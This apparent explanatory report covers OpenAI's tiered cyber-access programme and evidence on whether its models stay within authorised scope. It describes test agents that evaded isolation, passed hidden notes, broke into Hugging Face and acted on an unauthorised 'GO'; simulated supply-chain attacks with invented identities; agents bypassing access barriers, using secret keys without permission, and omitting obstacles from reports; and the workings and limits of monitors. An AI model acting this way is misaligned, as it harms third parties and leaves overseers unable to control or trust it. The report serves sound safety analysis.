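The ordinary cyber safeguards should also make distillation less useful to an attacker. A default account that completes only a few per cent of exploit tasks yields few exploits to train on. OpenAI also hides the model's full chain of thought from outside users, so a copier sees the answer but not all the reasoning behind it. Neither measure stops someone from copying general programming skill, which is also useful for attacks. A compromised Daybreak account would provide much better training data, since it could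 produce exploits that the default safeguards block.

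## Who can use the models with fewer cyber restrictions?

Only people and organisations OpenAI has approved can use its models with fewer cyber restrictions. They apply to a programme called Daybreak, which has two tiers. Daybreak Blue gives defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer blocks, and Daybreak Red gives vetted teams models trained for security work. As of early December 2026, the models known to be in the programme came from the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 generations. There was no known announcement that GPT-6.2 Astra or GPT-6.2 Sol had been added.

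### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI was already sorting its cyber users by how far it trusted them before it had a model rated Critical. VPNCentral's *OpenAI Daybreak Aims to Find, Fix, and Verify Software Vulnerabilities Faster* reports that it had three levels of access by May. The first was GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. The second gave verified defenders the same model through Trusted Access for Cyber, for work such as reviewing code, analysing malicious software and checking patches. The third was a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber, for authorised attacks on an organisation's own defences. OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026) reports that the company released the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber in June, when it expanded the programme.

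Defenders were still unhappy in August, when Axios reported that many of them were getting high refusal rates from all the leading AI models. On 10 August OpenAI divided Daybreak into Blue and Red and released another security model, GPT-5.6-Cyber. Blue covers nearly the same jobs as Trusted Access for Cyber did, and Red took over the specialised models. A day later OpenAI offered both tiers through Amazon Bedrock, which Amazon Web Services (AWS) customers use to access AI models (OpenAI, *Daybreak models are now available on AWS*, 2026).

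Other developers have made similar arrangements. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that Google gave its Gemini 4 Argon model to vetted defenders first, and that Anthropic rebuilt its verification programme around three tiers in October.

### Who qualifies and how OpenAI checks them

Both tiers accept individuals and organisations that do authorised security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) recommends that most defenders start with Blue. Teams can request Red if their authorised work includes advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming. OpenAI's developer documentation, *Daybreak Red*, adds that the Red models need separate approval and provisioning, so Blue access doesn't include them.

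OpenAI says it controls access through identity verification, account security, monitoring, restrictions on use, and legal attestations, which are formal statements that applicants can be held to. It has published much less about how it applies these checks. The August announcement doesn't specify which documents an applicant must show, how OpenAI confirms that an organisation is what it claims to be, or how many applicants it turns down.

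Since 1 September, every individual account in Daybreak has needed a hardware security key, a small physical device required to log in. Someone who tricks a defender into revealing a password still can't get into the account without the key. For GPT-6 Cyber, the newest model in Red, OpenAI also requires by default that API requests come from approved networks. Both rules address the danger, included in OpenAI's threat model, of an attacker taking over an approved defender's account.

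They do much less about an approved user who misbehaves. Suppose the bank engineer from the earlier example passes every check and then points the model at a rival bank's server. Identity verification establishes who the engineer is, but not whether the rival agreed to the test. The August announcement describes no step in which the target's owner confirms permission. OpenAI therefore has to rely on the engineer's attestation, its own monitoring, and the model's training to stay within its authorised scope. Penetration testers, who are paid to try to break into their clients' systems, normally work under a contract that lists the targets, so OpenAI could in principle ask to see one. That would slow urgent work and be hard to do for thousands of users.

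By September, Daybreak included thousands of defenders across 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces, according to OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026). These included cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement. Later that month, OpenAI said it would offer access to the government of Ukraine to help protect civilian infrastructure. Some of these bodies also do work that isn't defensive, so the restrictions on how they use the models matter more than whether they are called defenders.

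### What each tier unlocks

| | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| Intended users | Most defenders | Teams with authority to do advanced vulnerability research, exploit development or red-teaming |
| Models | General models: GPT-5.6 Sol from August, later GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and GPT-6 Astra for some customers | Security-trained models: GPT-5.6-Cyber from August, and GPT-6 Cyber from November, at first for selected customers |
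| What OpenAI relaxes | The system-level checks that block many security requests | Many of the model's own refusals as well |
| What remains | The model's trained refusals, monitoring, and rules on approved use | Some refusals, monitoring, rules on approved use, and approved networks for GPT-6 Cyber's API |

Defenders in the Blue tier use the same general model as everyone else, but OpenAI removes the separate systems that screen requests and answers. The model can still decline requests. For example, OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol still refuses penetration testing of production systems, the live systems a business runs on. Testers in the Red tier use a different model, which OpenAI has trained to refuse less.

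OpenAI measured the effect with a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or bypassing a login check. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with default safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Removing the system-level checks made almost no difference because the model itself refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%, up from 57.3% for GPT-5.5-Cyber.

For simpler exploit work the result was the opposite, since Blue access took GPT-5.6 Sol from completing very few demonstration exploits to completing most of them. Blue is therefore a large change for a defender who needs to demonstrate a single flaw, but a very small one for a team that wants to rehearse a complete attack. (The 95.0% measures how often the model responds to a request, so it doesn't show how often the result would work.)

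GPT-5.6-Cyber, a Red model, did worse than GPT-5.6 Sol on an OpenAI test of finding flaws and writing them up. OpenAI attributes this to shorter, less detailed reports, which is a drawback because maintainers depend on those reports to fix flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol with Blue access also did best on ExploitBench under the standard step limit. For that generation, the main benefit of Red access was fewer refusals.

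Some customers also said the model was more skilled. The chief technology officer of SpecterOps, the firm that helped AISI build its Zero Energy range, said GPT-5.6-Cyber had finished work in under a day that earlier models had not resolved in weeks of intermittent effort. OpenAI chose the quotation for its own announcement, so it shows what the model can do in a favorable case.

OpenAI also encourages customers to limit what the models can do by themselves. It recommends running them in isolated environments, away from sensitive live systems and the open internet. It "strongly" encourages, but does not require, using a mode in Codex that reviews actions needing extra permissions before they run.

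### The same requests from three accounts

Suppose the bank's engineer suspects a flaw in the code that checks who is asking for a statement. The engineer asks a model to review the code, write a patch, and prove that the flaw is exploitable. The table shows what OpenAI's published rules and test results imply for three kinds of account.

| Request | Ordinary user | Daybreak Blue defender | Daybreak Red tester |
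|---|---|---|---|
| Review the code for flaws | Generally yes, but OpenAI restricts large-scale searches by AI agents | Yes, a listed use | Yes |
| Write a patch and check that it works | Generally yes | Yes, a listed use | Yes |
| Prove that the flaw is exploitable | Usually no: GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks | Officially a job for Red, but GPT-6 Astra completed 92% of such tasks with Blue access | Yes, on systems the tester has permission to test |

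The first column is based mainly on GPT-6 Astra. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that Astra's general version can do defensive work. GPT-6.2 has tighter defaults, so ordinary users may get more refusals in the first two rows too.

In the AWS Marketplace listing *OpenAI Daybreak Red*, OpenAI describes GPT-5.6-Cyber as suitable for developing proofs of concept, validating exploit chains and running penetration tests with a defined scope. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Cyber as a model for both finding flaws and developing fixes, so testers don't need another model for the patch.

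The middle cell of the last row is less certain. OpenAI lists finding vulnerabilities, reviewing code and validating patches as uses for Blue, but assigns "exploit validation" to Red. SiliconANGLE took this to mean that Blue doesn't support working out whether a newly discovered flaw can be exploited. Yet the 92% in the table suggests that this usually works in practice. Most likely, the list describes what each tier is for, and Blue's technical limits allow more than the list does. Blue will probably give a defender a simple demonstration, but will probably refuse when the proof requires combining several flaws. The approved-use rules may not permit even the simple demonstration, so a careful engineer would ask OpenAI before relying on it.

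An engineer with no Daybreak access can also hire a testing firm that has Red access. The bank then gets its proof without holding an account that can produce exploits. OpenAI is encouraging something similar through its Daybreak Defense Network, whose partners have built OpenAI's cyber models into more than 35 products and services.

### Are GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in Daybreak?

At launch on 17 November, OpenAI said it would work to bring both GPT-6.2 models to Daybreak, which implies that they were not yet there. Two weeks later, it listed the Daybreak models that eligible AWS customers could use, and neither GPT-6.2 model was among them. The Blue models on the list were GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026).

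Some defenders may have access anyway, because the list covers only Amazon's service and OpenAI could have opened GPT-6.2 to some Blue customers through its own API first. But a delay would fit what happened with the previous flagship, GPT-6 Astra, when approval for Blue did not mean immediate access. OpenAI released Astra to the public on 3 September, and on 5 November it was still extending "early" access through Blue to more organisations and individual researchers, as Riley reported.

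In the meantime, an approved defender who chooses GPT-6.2 Astra presumably gets the default safeguards. If so, the older GPT-6 Astra with Blue access would be more useful for writing a demonstration exploit, even though GPT-6.2 Astra is more capable. The newer model may still be better for reviewing code or writing patches, where the default safeguards interfere less.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol are unlikely to appear in Red, which OpenAI reserves for its security-trained models. GPT-6.2 Cyber is this generation's model for Red.

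### GPT-6 Cyber and its results on real software

GPT-6 Cyber, the version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised vulnerability research, went first to a select group of Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, through the API and Codex. OpenAI planned to extend it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks and to set up a separate Red group for defenders of critical infrastructure. It also began opening GPT-5.6-Cyber, its August model, to every Red customer that day. Some approved teams had waited until November for that model, so Red membership, like Blue membership, doesn't guarantee access to the latest one. By 1 December eligible AWS customers could use GPT-6 Cyber too. JPMorgan Chase uses OpenAI's Cyber models on Bedrock for red-teaming and penetration testing.

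The largest published result concerns Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. OpenAI says the model reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities, meaning it made each flaw occur again, and developed working exploits for 948 (55%) of them, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026). The success rate over all the flaws the model attempted could be lower, because the 1,724 excludes any it failed to reproduce.

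GPT-5.6 Sol exploited 166 flaws with the same supporting software, so the newer model exploited 5.7 times as many. But GPT-5.6 Sol is a general model, so GPT-5.6-Cyber would have been a fairer comparison. On the ExploitGym benchmark, where OpenAI compared the two security models, the gap was much smaller, at 48.5% to 32.1%.

Working exploits help defenders decide which known flaws to fix first. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a flaw can wait, because a better model or a patient person might still exploit some of the other 776 flaws.

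The Firefox result is better evidence of the model's ability to do original research because it involves unknown flaws. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and reproducible tests for 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated high severity. (Mozilla's rating applies to a single flaw and is unrelated to OpenAI's High threshold.) The model also showed that 30 known issues were more serious than earlier reports indicated.

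Mozilla's role matters because its engineers know the browser well and gain nothing by exaggerating its faults. Riley reports that Mozilla has shipped fixes for many of the 81. Bot Mutiny also mentions a press report that Mozilla credited OpenAI in its security advisory for Firefox 159. A credit would confirm that OpenAI had reported real flaws, but not, by itself, the total or how much human help the model had. No known statement from Mozilla vouches for the figure of 81, but it is still credible because Mozilla could easily contradict a false claim about its own severity ratings.

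OpenAI says GPT-6 Cyber beats GPT-6 Astra on most cyber tasks. In an outside test, which Riley attributes to Irregular, the two performed roughly equally, and GPT-6 Cyber had a clear advantage only on long tasks with many steps.

### GPT-6.2 Cyber and the agreement with Amazon

At Amazon's re:Invent conference in Las Vegas on 1 December, OpenAI announced that it was putting its Cyber models on Bedrock (OpenAI, 2026, *OpenAI and AWS expand partnership at re:Invent*). They included GPT-6.2 Cyber, which OpenAI described as "coming soon", with stronger performance on cyber tasks and more efficient use of tokens. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on stage that the model would be eligible for Bedrock on the day of its release (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*).

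凤凰网's *OpenAI发布GPT-6.2 Cyber，瞄准网络安全市场* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that eligible customers will get early access to GPT-6.2 Cyber through the API, Codex and Bedrock, but that OpenAI has set no date for wider release and has published no price. Some news reports nevertheless treated the announcement as a launch. The announcement also included no test results and no figure for the token savings. The 948 Linux flaws, the 81 Firefox flaws and the 48.5% on ExploitGym are results for GPT-6 Cyber, and any article that attributes them to GPT-6.2 Cyber is wrong.

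GPT-6.2 Cyber will probably be the stronger of the two, given GPT-6.2 Astra's gains over GPT-6 Astra. It is not known how much stronger it will be, or whether OpenAI will again start with a small group inside Red.

OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits to help organisations start using Daybreak. The conditions are fairly narrow:

- The customer must be an eligible AWS customer in an essential services industry.
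- Each customer can receive $50,000.
- The credits apply only to qualifying Daybreak models on Bedrock.
- They expire on 31 March 2027.

The money covers 500 customers at $50,000 each. AISI's median run against its simulated company network cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra, so $50,000 would pay for about 116 such runs if a Cyber model cost the same. That is plenty for a first round of testing at a small utility, but not for continuous testing over several years. Customers who want to spend their credits on GPT-6.2 Cyber also lose time while they wait for OpenAI to release it.

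AWS plans to use GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber in Continuum, its service for dealing with vulnerabilities in code. OpenAI is connecting Continuum to Daybreak so that teams can decide which flaws need attention first and test fixes before releasing them. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, said the industry logged 18,000 new vulnerabilities in 2020 and now sees about that many every month. At that rate, a security team can't treat every flaw as urgent, so help with prioritizing them may be more useful than a model that finds more.

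### Subsidised access for smaller organisations

The Amazon credits are worth much less than the $1 billion that OpenAI committed in September to subsidised Daybreak access, training, technical support and partnerships. It is unclear whether the credits count towards that sum. OpenAI gives priority to water systems, electricity grid operators, state and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and the maintainers of open-source software, starting in the United States. It aimed for defenders to use the subsidised access within six months, or by early March 2027.

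OpenAI doesn't explain how it values the access. If it counts subsidised use at list prices, the programme will cost the company much less than $1 billion, although a water utility would benefit just as much.

The subsidy addresses a common objection to tiered access, that it favours large companies with security teams and lawyers who can handle an application. A bigger obstacle for many small organisations is having nobody to act on the results. A town's water system might have one technician, who also looks after the office computers and could do little with a list of 200 confirmed flaws. OpenAI acknowledges that access is only useful with training and support. It has started a pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, which provides shared cyber defences to US public bodies. The pilot is meant to give an initial group of public-sector and water-system defenders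 guided training and hands-on help with fixing the flaws the models find.

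## Do the models stay within what they are authorised to do?

OpenAI's recent models usually stay within their authorised scope (the systems and actions that the person in charge has permitted), but they don't do so reliably. GPT-6 Astra never took the forbidden shortcut in OpenAI's best-known test of this, but it attacked targets outside its scope in 60 of 499 runs in AISI's simulations. Much less information is public about GPT-6.2.

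Controlling who gets access doesn't solve this problem. Suppose the bank's engineer has Daybreak access and asks an agent to test a copy of the statements server. The agent gets stuck, finds a password for a supplier's live system, and logs in to look for a workaround. The engineer passed every identity check and asked for nothing improper, so the model had no reason to refuse the request, but the agent still broke into the supplier's system.

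### The Hugging Face incident

Something similar happened on a larger scale in July 2026, during OpenAI's own cyber tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces most of the activity to an unreleased research model about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol. Many copies of the model, running with reduced safeguards, were working on ExploitGym, the exploit-writing benchmark. Each was supposed to work alone and without internet access.

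Agents had been getting around both restrictions since May. They left notes for one another in an internal service that supplied software packages, and they also used it to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. But the people who handled an outage of the service in early July didn't know what it meant, so they repaired the service and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had a new message board and were online again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several such warning signs.

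The tests gave the agents a strong incentive to cheat. The 898 ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that were stuck began searching other companies' systems for answers. Between 10 and 12 July, they used leaked credentials and previously unknown flaws to break into Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained some private data.

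The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most of the agents already had the answer they needed, but they had read that the benchmark also checked how a model found it, a check that OpenAI's version did not include.

Some agents wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was probably unauthorised. One paused for that reason, then continued when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" on the message board. Others refused to take part. The same model could therefore behave well or badly in nearly the same situation, so its behaviour is hard to predict from a few tests.

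Hugging Face discovered the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July, before anyone had identified the source. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no tampering with public models. Its staff tried to analyse the log of more than 17,000 events with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The staff used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. The attacking agents, by contrast, were running without most of their safeguards.

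OpenAI linked its agents to the break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he believed there was no malicious intent on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The lack of malice is somewhat reassuring, but it also means a search for malicious users would have found nobody.

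### What OpenAI changed in its tests and training

Besides isolating its research systems more strictly, OpenAI changed how it trains its models. It is expanding the use of graders that check how a model completed a task as well as whether it did, and that reward the model for stopping or asking for help when a task is broken. New exercises teach models to distrust instructions from other agents that have no authority to give them.

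These changes address the causes that OpenAI identified, but they leave a difficult trade-off. Agents are useful for security research largely because they persist, since most attempts fail. A model that stops at the first "access denied" message will miss flaws that a human tester would find, so the training has to teach it which obstacles it is meant to get past.

### The honeypot test

After the incident, OpenAI built a test that offers the model a similar unauthorised shortcut. For some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, OpenAI placed a second copy of the answer in a part of the surrounding test system that the model had no permission to attack. Breaking into this decoy, called a honeypot, takes real effort, but less than solving the assigned task. The main result is the share of runs in which the model attacks the honeypot.

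| Model | Runs with an attack on the decoy | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.4% | Maximum reasoning effort, without cyber safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0% | Same as above |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07%, reportedly down from 5.51% | Not known |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | No published figure found | – |

OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra gives 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol instead of 55.4%. It doesn't specify the reasoning effort, which may account for the difference.

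GPT-6 Astra's result is impressive because the model rarely succeeded by legitimate means. At maximum effort it solved only 1.3% of the assigned tasks, so in nearly 99 out of 100 runs it failed and still did not attack the decoy. Its true attack rate may not be exactly zero, though. OpenAI also reports that the model arguably tried to contact other agents in 0.2% of cases in this test, which implies at least 400 runs. No attacks in 400 runs would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.7%.

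The original source of the GPT-6 Cyber figures could not be found. A rate of 0.07% could come from a single attack in about 1,400 runs, which would not show that GPT-6 Cyber behaves worse than GPT-6 Astra. The 5.51% rate matches neither figure for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it must come from another model or different test conditions.

The 55.4% figure for GPT-5.6 Sol doesn't describe the product that customers used. OpenAI says in its account of the incident that the tendency to attack test infrastructure can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with ChatGPT's normal instructions and supporting software. If the same reduction applied to GPT-5.6 Sol in this test, the figure would be about 0.6% or less.

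### How the test relates to training

Six days after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to clarify that it had not built honeypot exercises to train the model for this test or to reproduce the incident. But its training does penalise cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks, so the test measures whether the model also avoids them when it has an unfamiliar opportunity.

GPT-6 Astra might have learned a general rule to respect the limits of its task, or only that attacking the test system is a kind of cheating that gets penalised. Either would produce a score of 0% here, but only the general rule would protect the bank's supplier, whose system is not part of any test. OpenAI accepts that the result is limited evidence about other tasks, since the test involves only two planted services and one unusual kind of challenge.

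Some of OpenAI's other tests are further from the training. It built the first two in this table after GPT-6 Astra had finished training.

| What the test counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to get around a refusal from Codex's automatic reviewer | 5% | 0% |
| Working around a barrier such as an "access denied" error | 64% | 19% |
| Harmful or unauthorised outcomes in simulated office work, with the usual rules on asking for confirmation | 8.0% | 3.0% |
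| Serious misconduct flags in replayed coding tasks | 0.135% | 0.063% |

GPT-6 Astra did better on all four tests, but in the second it still worked around nearly one barrier in five. Most of those situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran the test without the extra controls that might have stopped the model.

The test in the last row is the closest to ordinary work. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex and had each model redo the final step in a simulated workspace. GPT-6 Astra received 34 serious flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. At GPT-6 Astra's rate, a company that ran 10,000 such tasks a day would get about six serious flags daily.

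In one flagged case, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to find out why people were getting duplicate notifications. The model took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages without asking permission. The bank example involves the same kind of mistake. GPT-6 Astra had fewer flags than GPT-5.6 Sol overall but more for searching for credentials, which is unfortunate for a model with a Critical cyber rating.

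### AISI's simulated supply-chain attacks

Incidents also occurred in outside testing. On 3 August, AISI told OpenAI that models had gone beyond the scope of a routine cyber test that began in late July. OpenAI says two of the 19 incidents involved GPT-5.6 Sol and the rest involved another developer's models. The counts don't show which models were more likely to do this, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of runs for each.

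AISI then designed a test for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker reaches a target by slipping malicious code into software that the target and many others use. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes giving the model a cyber challenge in an environment simulated entirely by another AI system. The model appeared to have been given internet access by accident, and earlier attempts at the challenge had failed. AISI turned off the classifiers that would normally block such activity. None of the model's actions reached a real system.

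GPT-6 Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs, or 12%, when its instructions didn't mention whether it could use the internet. Its actions included submitting malicious code to a simulated open-source project and inventing identities to deceive the developers. When AISI made the ban on internet access more explicit, the model attacked out-of-scope targets in 2 of 500 runs, or 0.4%.

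In a group of runs that AISI considered more likely to produce violations, the model's reasoning mentioned scope every time. According to AISI's findings in the OpenAI system card, the model often asked the user for permission (81%) but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated messages (27%). In some of those cases, its reasoning had identified the messages as automated.

This is a practical problem for anyone who leaves an agent working overnight, because a request for permission protects people only if the agent treats silence as a "no". The large effect of explicit instructions is more encouraging, because a security team can easily write down its limits. A rate of 0.4% is still one violation in 250 runs, but AISI designed the scenarios to provoke violations, so routine work should produce fewer.

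### Why OpenAI's and AISI's results can both be right

OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI found that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than both GPT-5.6 Sol and the older GPT-5.5.

In OpenAI's test, the forbidden target was part of the test system, and attacking it was clearly the kind of cheating that training penalises. AISI's simulation instead included what looked like the open internet, with outside projects that might help the model finish its task. A model can learn not to attack the system testing it without learning to avoid attacking third parties. Unclear instructions probably don't explain the difference in behaviour, because OpenAI's test also required the model to infer an unstated limit.

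Greater skill may also have raised GPT-6 Astra's violation rate in AISI's test. A supply-chain attack takes many steps, and a weaker model might give up or fail before it does anything that counts as a violation. OpenAI's decoy, by contrast, was easy enough for GPT-5.6 Sol to attack. If so, GPT-6 Astra could be less inclined to break rules in general and still do more damage when it does.

The main reason to doubt AISI's 12% figure is that the test was simulated. GPT-6 Astra often considered whether the environment was fake, and sometimes correctly spotted errors in it. If the model attacks only when it correctly concludes that nothing is real, the figure greatly overstates the danger. AISI was running further experiments on this. However, a model that misbehaves whenever it thinks a situation is fake could also misbehave in a real one by mistake. AISI pointed out that other developers' models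 had wrongly described parts of their environment as simulated before acting outside their scope in real incidents.

OpenAI's results are good evidence of improvement in the situations it tested, but AISI's results show that the improvement doesn't extend to every situation. AISI's result is more useful for a security team's planning because its scenario resembles the team's own work, with a difficult technical goal, a capable agent and an internet connection accidentally left open.

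### What is known about GPT-6.2

This autumn, OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it fell short on staying within scope, which was already a condition of release. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most of its conduct tests, especially those involving agents. Both new models were more likely to leave known obstacles out of their reports.

That omission matters in security work. If an access control blocks an agent and the agent finds another way in, the engineer needs to know about the block, both to judge the test result and to check whether the agent had permission to bypass it.

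Mowshowitz is less reassured by the similar scores. He thought GPT-6 Astra was already poorly aligned, and he argues that steady scores mean alignment is falling behind, because tests become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. The point about harder challenges is persuasive for cybersecurity, since the same rate of overreach does more harm when the model is better at breaking into systems.

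The GPT-6.2 system card also has a section on AISI's conduct tests. Mowshowitz headed his discussion of it "Misaligned!", which suggests that AISI found further problems. No figures from those tests were found, so it is unknown whether the 12% rate has risen or fallen. AISI's later success rates on its Zero Energy network measure skill at a permitted attack, so they don't show whether the models stay within what they are authorised to do.

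OpenAI found GPT-6.2 Astra harder to monitor than GPT-6 Astra in some tests. The newer model also more often showed signs of recognising that it was being tested, which limits what its good scores show about its behaviour outside tests.

### Monitoring and internal controls

Training doesn't remove the problem, so OpenAI also monitors its models for misalignment. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, it has done this in every customer session in which the model uses tools, for example to run commands or browse the web. An automated monitor examines the model's written reasoning, its actions and their results. It is meant to detect a model overstepping on its own, rather than a user with bad intentions, which is the purpose of the account reviews described earlier.

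The Critical rating also requires protection inside OpenAI, where models may work with fewer restrictions and closer to sensitive systems. OpenAI uses similar monitoring there and requires a new model to pass conduct tests before staff can use it. After a period of restricted use, the model becomes more widely available as a coding agent. The day after it released GPT-6.2, OpenAI described the same general sequence of containing models during research, testing and watching them during internal use, and monitoring them after release.

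The internal monitor alerts staff who can stop the work. For the most severe alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. That should be fast enough for a slow intrusion like the one in July, when agents spent days inside Hugging Face's systems. It is too slow if an agent is deleting a database, so OpenAI wants to eventually shut down severe cases automatically.

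OpenAI says that its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. The monitors it had at the time did not cover those tests, so extending coverage to them was an obvious improvement. But OpenAI tuned the current monitor using what it learned from the incident, so this result is weak evidence that the monitor would catch a different kind of misconduct.

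OpenAI relies mainly on the model to stay within what it is authorised to do, and treats monitoring as a second layer. One reason to favour this approach is that a monitor can assess whether an action is authorised only from the information available to it. It may detect an agent logging in to a supplier's server, but if the engineer never wrote down which systems were off limits, it can't reliably determine whether the supplier agreed to the access.

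## Did the general release open up what only vetted teams had before?

The general release did not open up most of what only vetted teams had before. GPT-6.2 Astra is probably about as good at hacking as GPT-6 Cyber, which OpenAI had released only to vetted teams twelve days earlier. But the public version almost certainly refuses most of the work those teams wanted GPT-6 Cyber for.

PYMNTS, a news site that covers payments and finance, gives a more alarming account in *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* (2026). It wrote on 19 November that GPT-6.2 has the cyber capabilities OpenAI had restricted to approved security teams two weeks earlier, and concluded that banks "must now assume attackers have the same tools their defenders do".

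The first statement is about what a model can do, so the conclusion about what people can get it to do follows only if the public product does everything the model is capable of. That is easy to assume because the shared Critical rating sounds like a description of the product.

### Where the claim holds

No known published test compares GPT-6.2 Astra with GPT-6 Cyber directly, but the indirect evidence favours PYMNTS's account. Extra security training raised GPT-6 Cyber's scores only modestly above GPT-6 Astra's. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored higher than GPT-6 Astra on OpenAI's private exploit test and was faster on AISI's simulated network. These gains come from different tests, so comparing them can't show which model is ahead.

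A stronger hint is OpenAI's statement in the GPT-6.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, that the two GPT-6.2 models are the most capable it has "released for cybersecurity tasks". Selected customers already had GPT-6 Cyber, so taken literally, the statement means that the new general models are better at these tasks than the specialised one. But OpenAI may have meant only models on general sale.

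If GPT-6.2 Astra is about as skilled as GPT-6 Cyber, then GPT-6 Cyber's results show roughly what Astra, which is on general sale, could do with its safeguards off. Shao reports that researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to build exploits for 948 Linux flaws, 588 of which were previously unknown. Someone with an ordinary user's access to a machine could use these exploits to take full control of it.

However, the public had most of the underlying skill before November. OpenAI built GPT-6 Cyber from GPT-6 Astra, which it had released to the public on 3 September, two months before the vetted teams received GPT-6 Cyber. That order of release makes sense only if OpenAI was restricting something other than that skill.

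The restricted Cyber models differ from OpenAI's other models in that OpenAI trained them to refuse less. OpenAI wasn't restricting models by their rating. It rated GPT-5.6-Cyber, its August security model, only High, yet kept it for vetted teams. In September it put GPT-6 Astra on general sale despite that model's Critical rating.

### Where it goes too far

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* that access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities would be more limited than access to the model itself. Testers would get them first, and Daybreak Blue customers later. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reported that the public version would do defensive tasks such as reviewing code, but that OpenAI had blocked exploit creation. GPT-6.2 has tighter restrictions than GPT-6 Astra.

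In the previous generation, GPT-5.6-Cyber responded to nearly all of OpenAI's advanced security requests, while the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol responded to almost none. In one example, OpenAI asked for a tool that would bypass a computer's password protection and read a browser's stored login data. GPT-5.6-Cyber agreed to write it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with and without the system-level safeguards, and so did GPT-5.5-Cyber, the security model that vetted teams had been using until then. No comparable figures are known for GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Cyber, but the gap has probably not closed, because OpenAI has since tightened restrictions on the public version.

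| | GPT-6.2 Astra, default version | GPT-6 Cyber | PYMNTS's claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill with safeguards off | Above GPT-6 Astra | Level with GPT-6 Astra or somewhat above it | Probably right |
| OpenAI's cyber rating | Critical | Critical | Right, but GPT-6 Astra already had this rating in September |
| Help with writing exploits | Usually refuses, judging by GPT-6 Astra's default version | Trained to help with authorised work | Wrong for ordinary accounts |

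AISI's safeguards-off tests don't rescue the claim. According to Constantin, the institute itself said that the results do not reflect public use.

OpenAI's later announcement also suggests that the general release lacked something vetted teams wanted. Two weeks after launching GPT-6.2, the company announced GPT-6.2 Cyber, which 凤凰网 reports will go first to eligible customers. Few vetted teams would need it if ordinary accounts already offered everything they wanted.

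The public product still gives attackers some help because it will generally review code for flaws, and an attacker can present stolen or open-source code as their own project. They could then write the exploit themselves or use a less capable model that doesn't refuse. OpenAI restricts large-scale searches by AI agents, but an attacker's request for a single review looks much like a developer's. PYMNTS's claim is therefore partly right about finding flaws. It would also be right about exploits for an attacker who found a good jailbreak or took over a Daybreak account.

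### What should a bank assume?

A bank with Daybreak access has better tools from OpenAI than a thief with an ordinary account. *OpenAI Subsidizes $1 Billion in Cybersecurity to Protect Community Banks* (PYMNTS, September 2026) reported that OpenAI would subsidise Daybreak access for community and regional banks, among other essential services.

A bank without Daybreak is in a worse position. It buys the same restricted product as the thief, but the thief may look for a way around a refusal that the bank's engineer accepts. The bank may therefore be able to do less with the product than the thief can.

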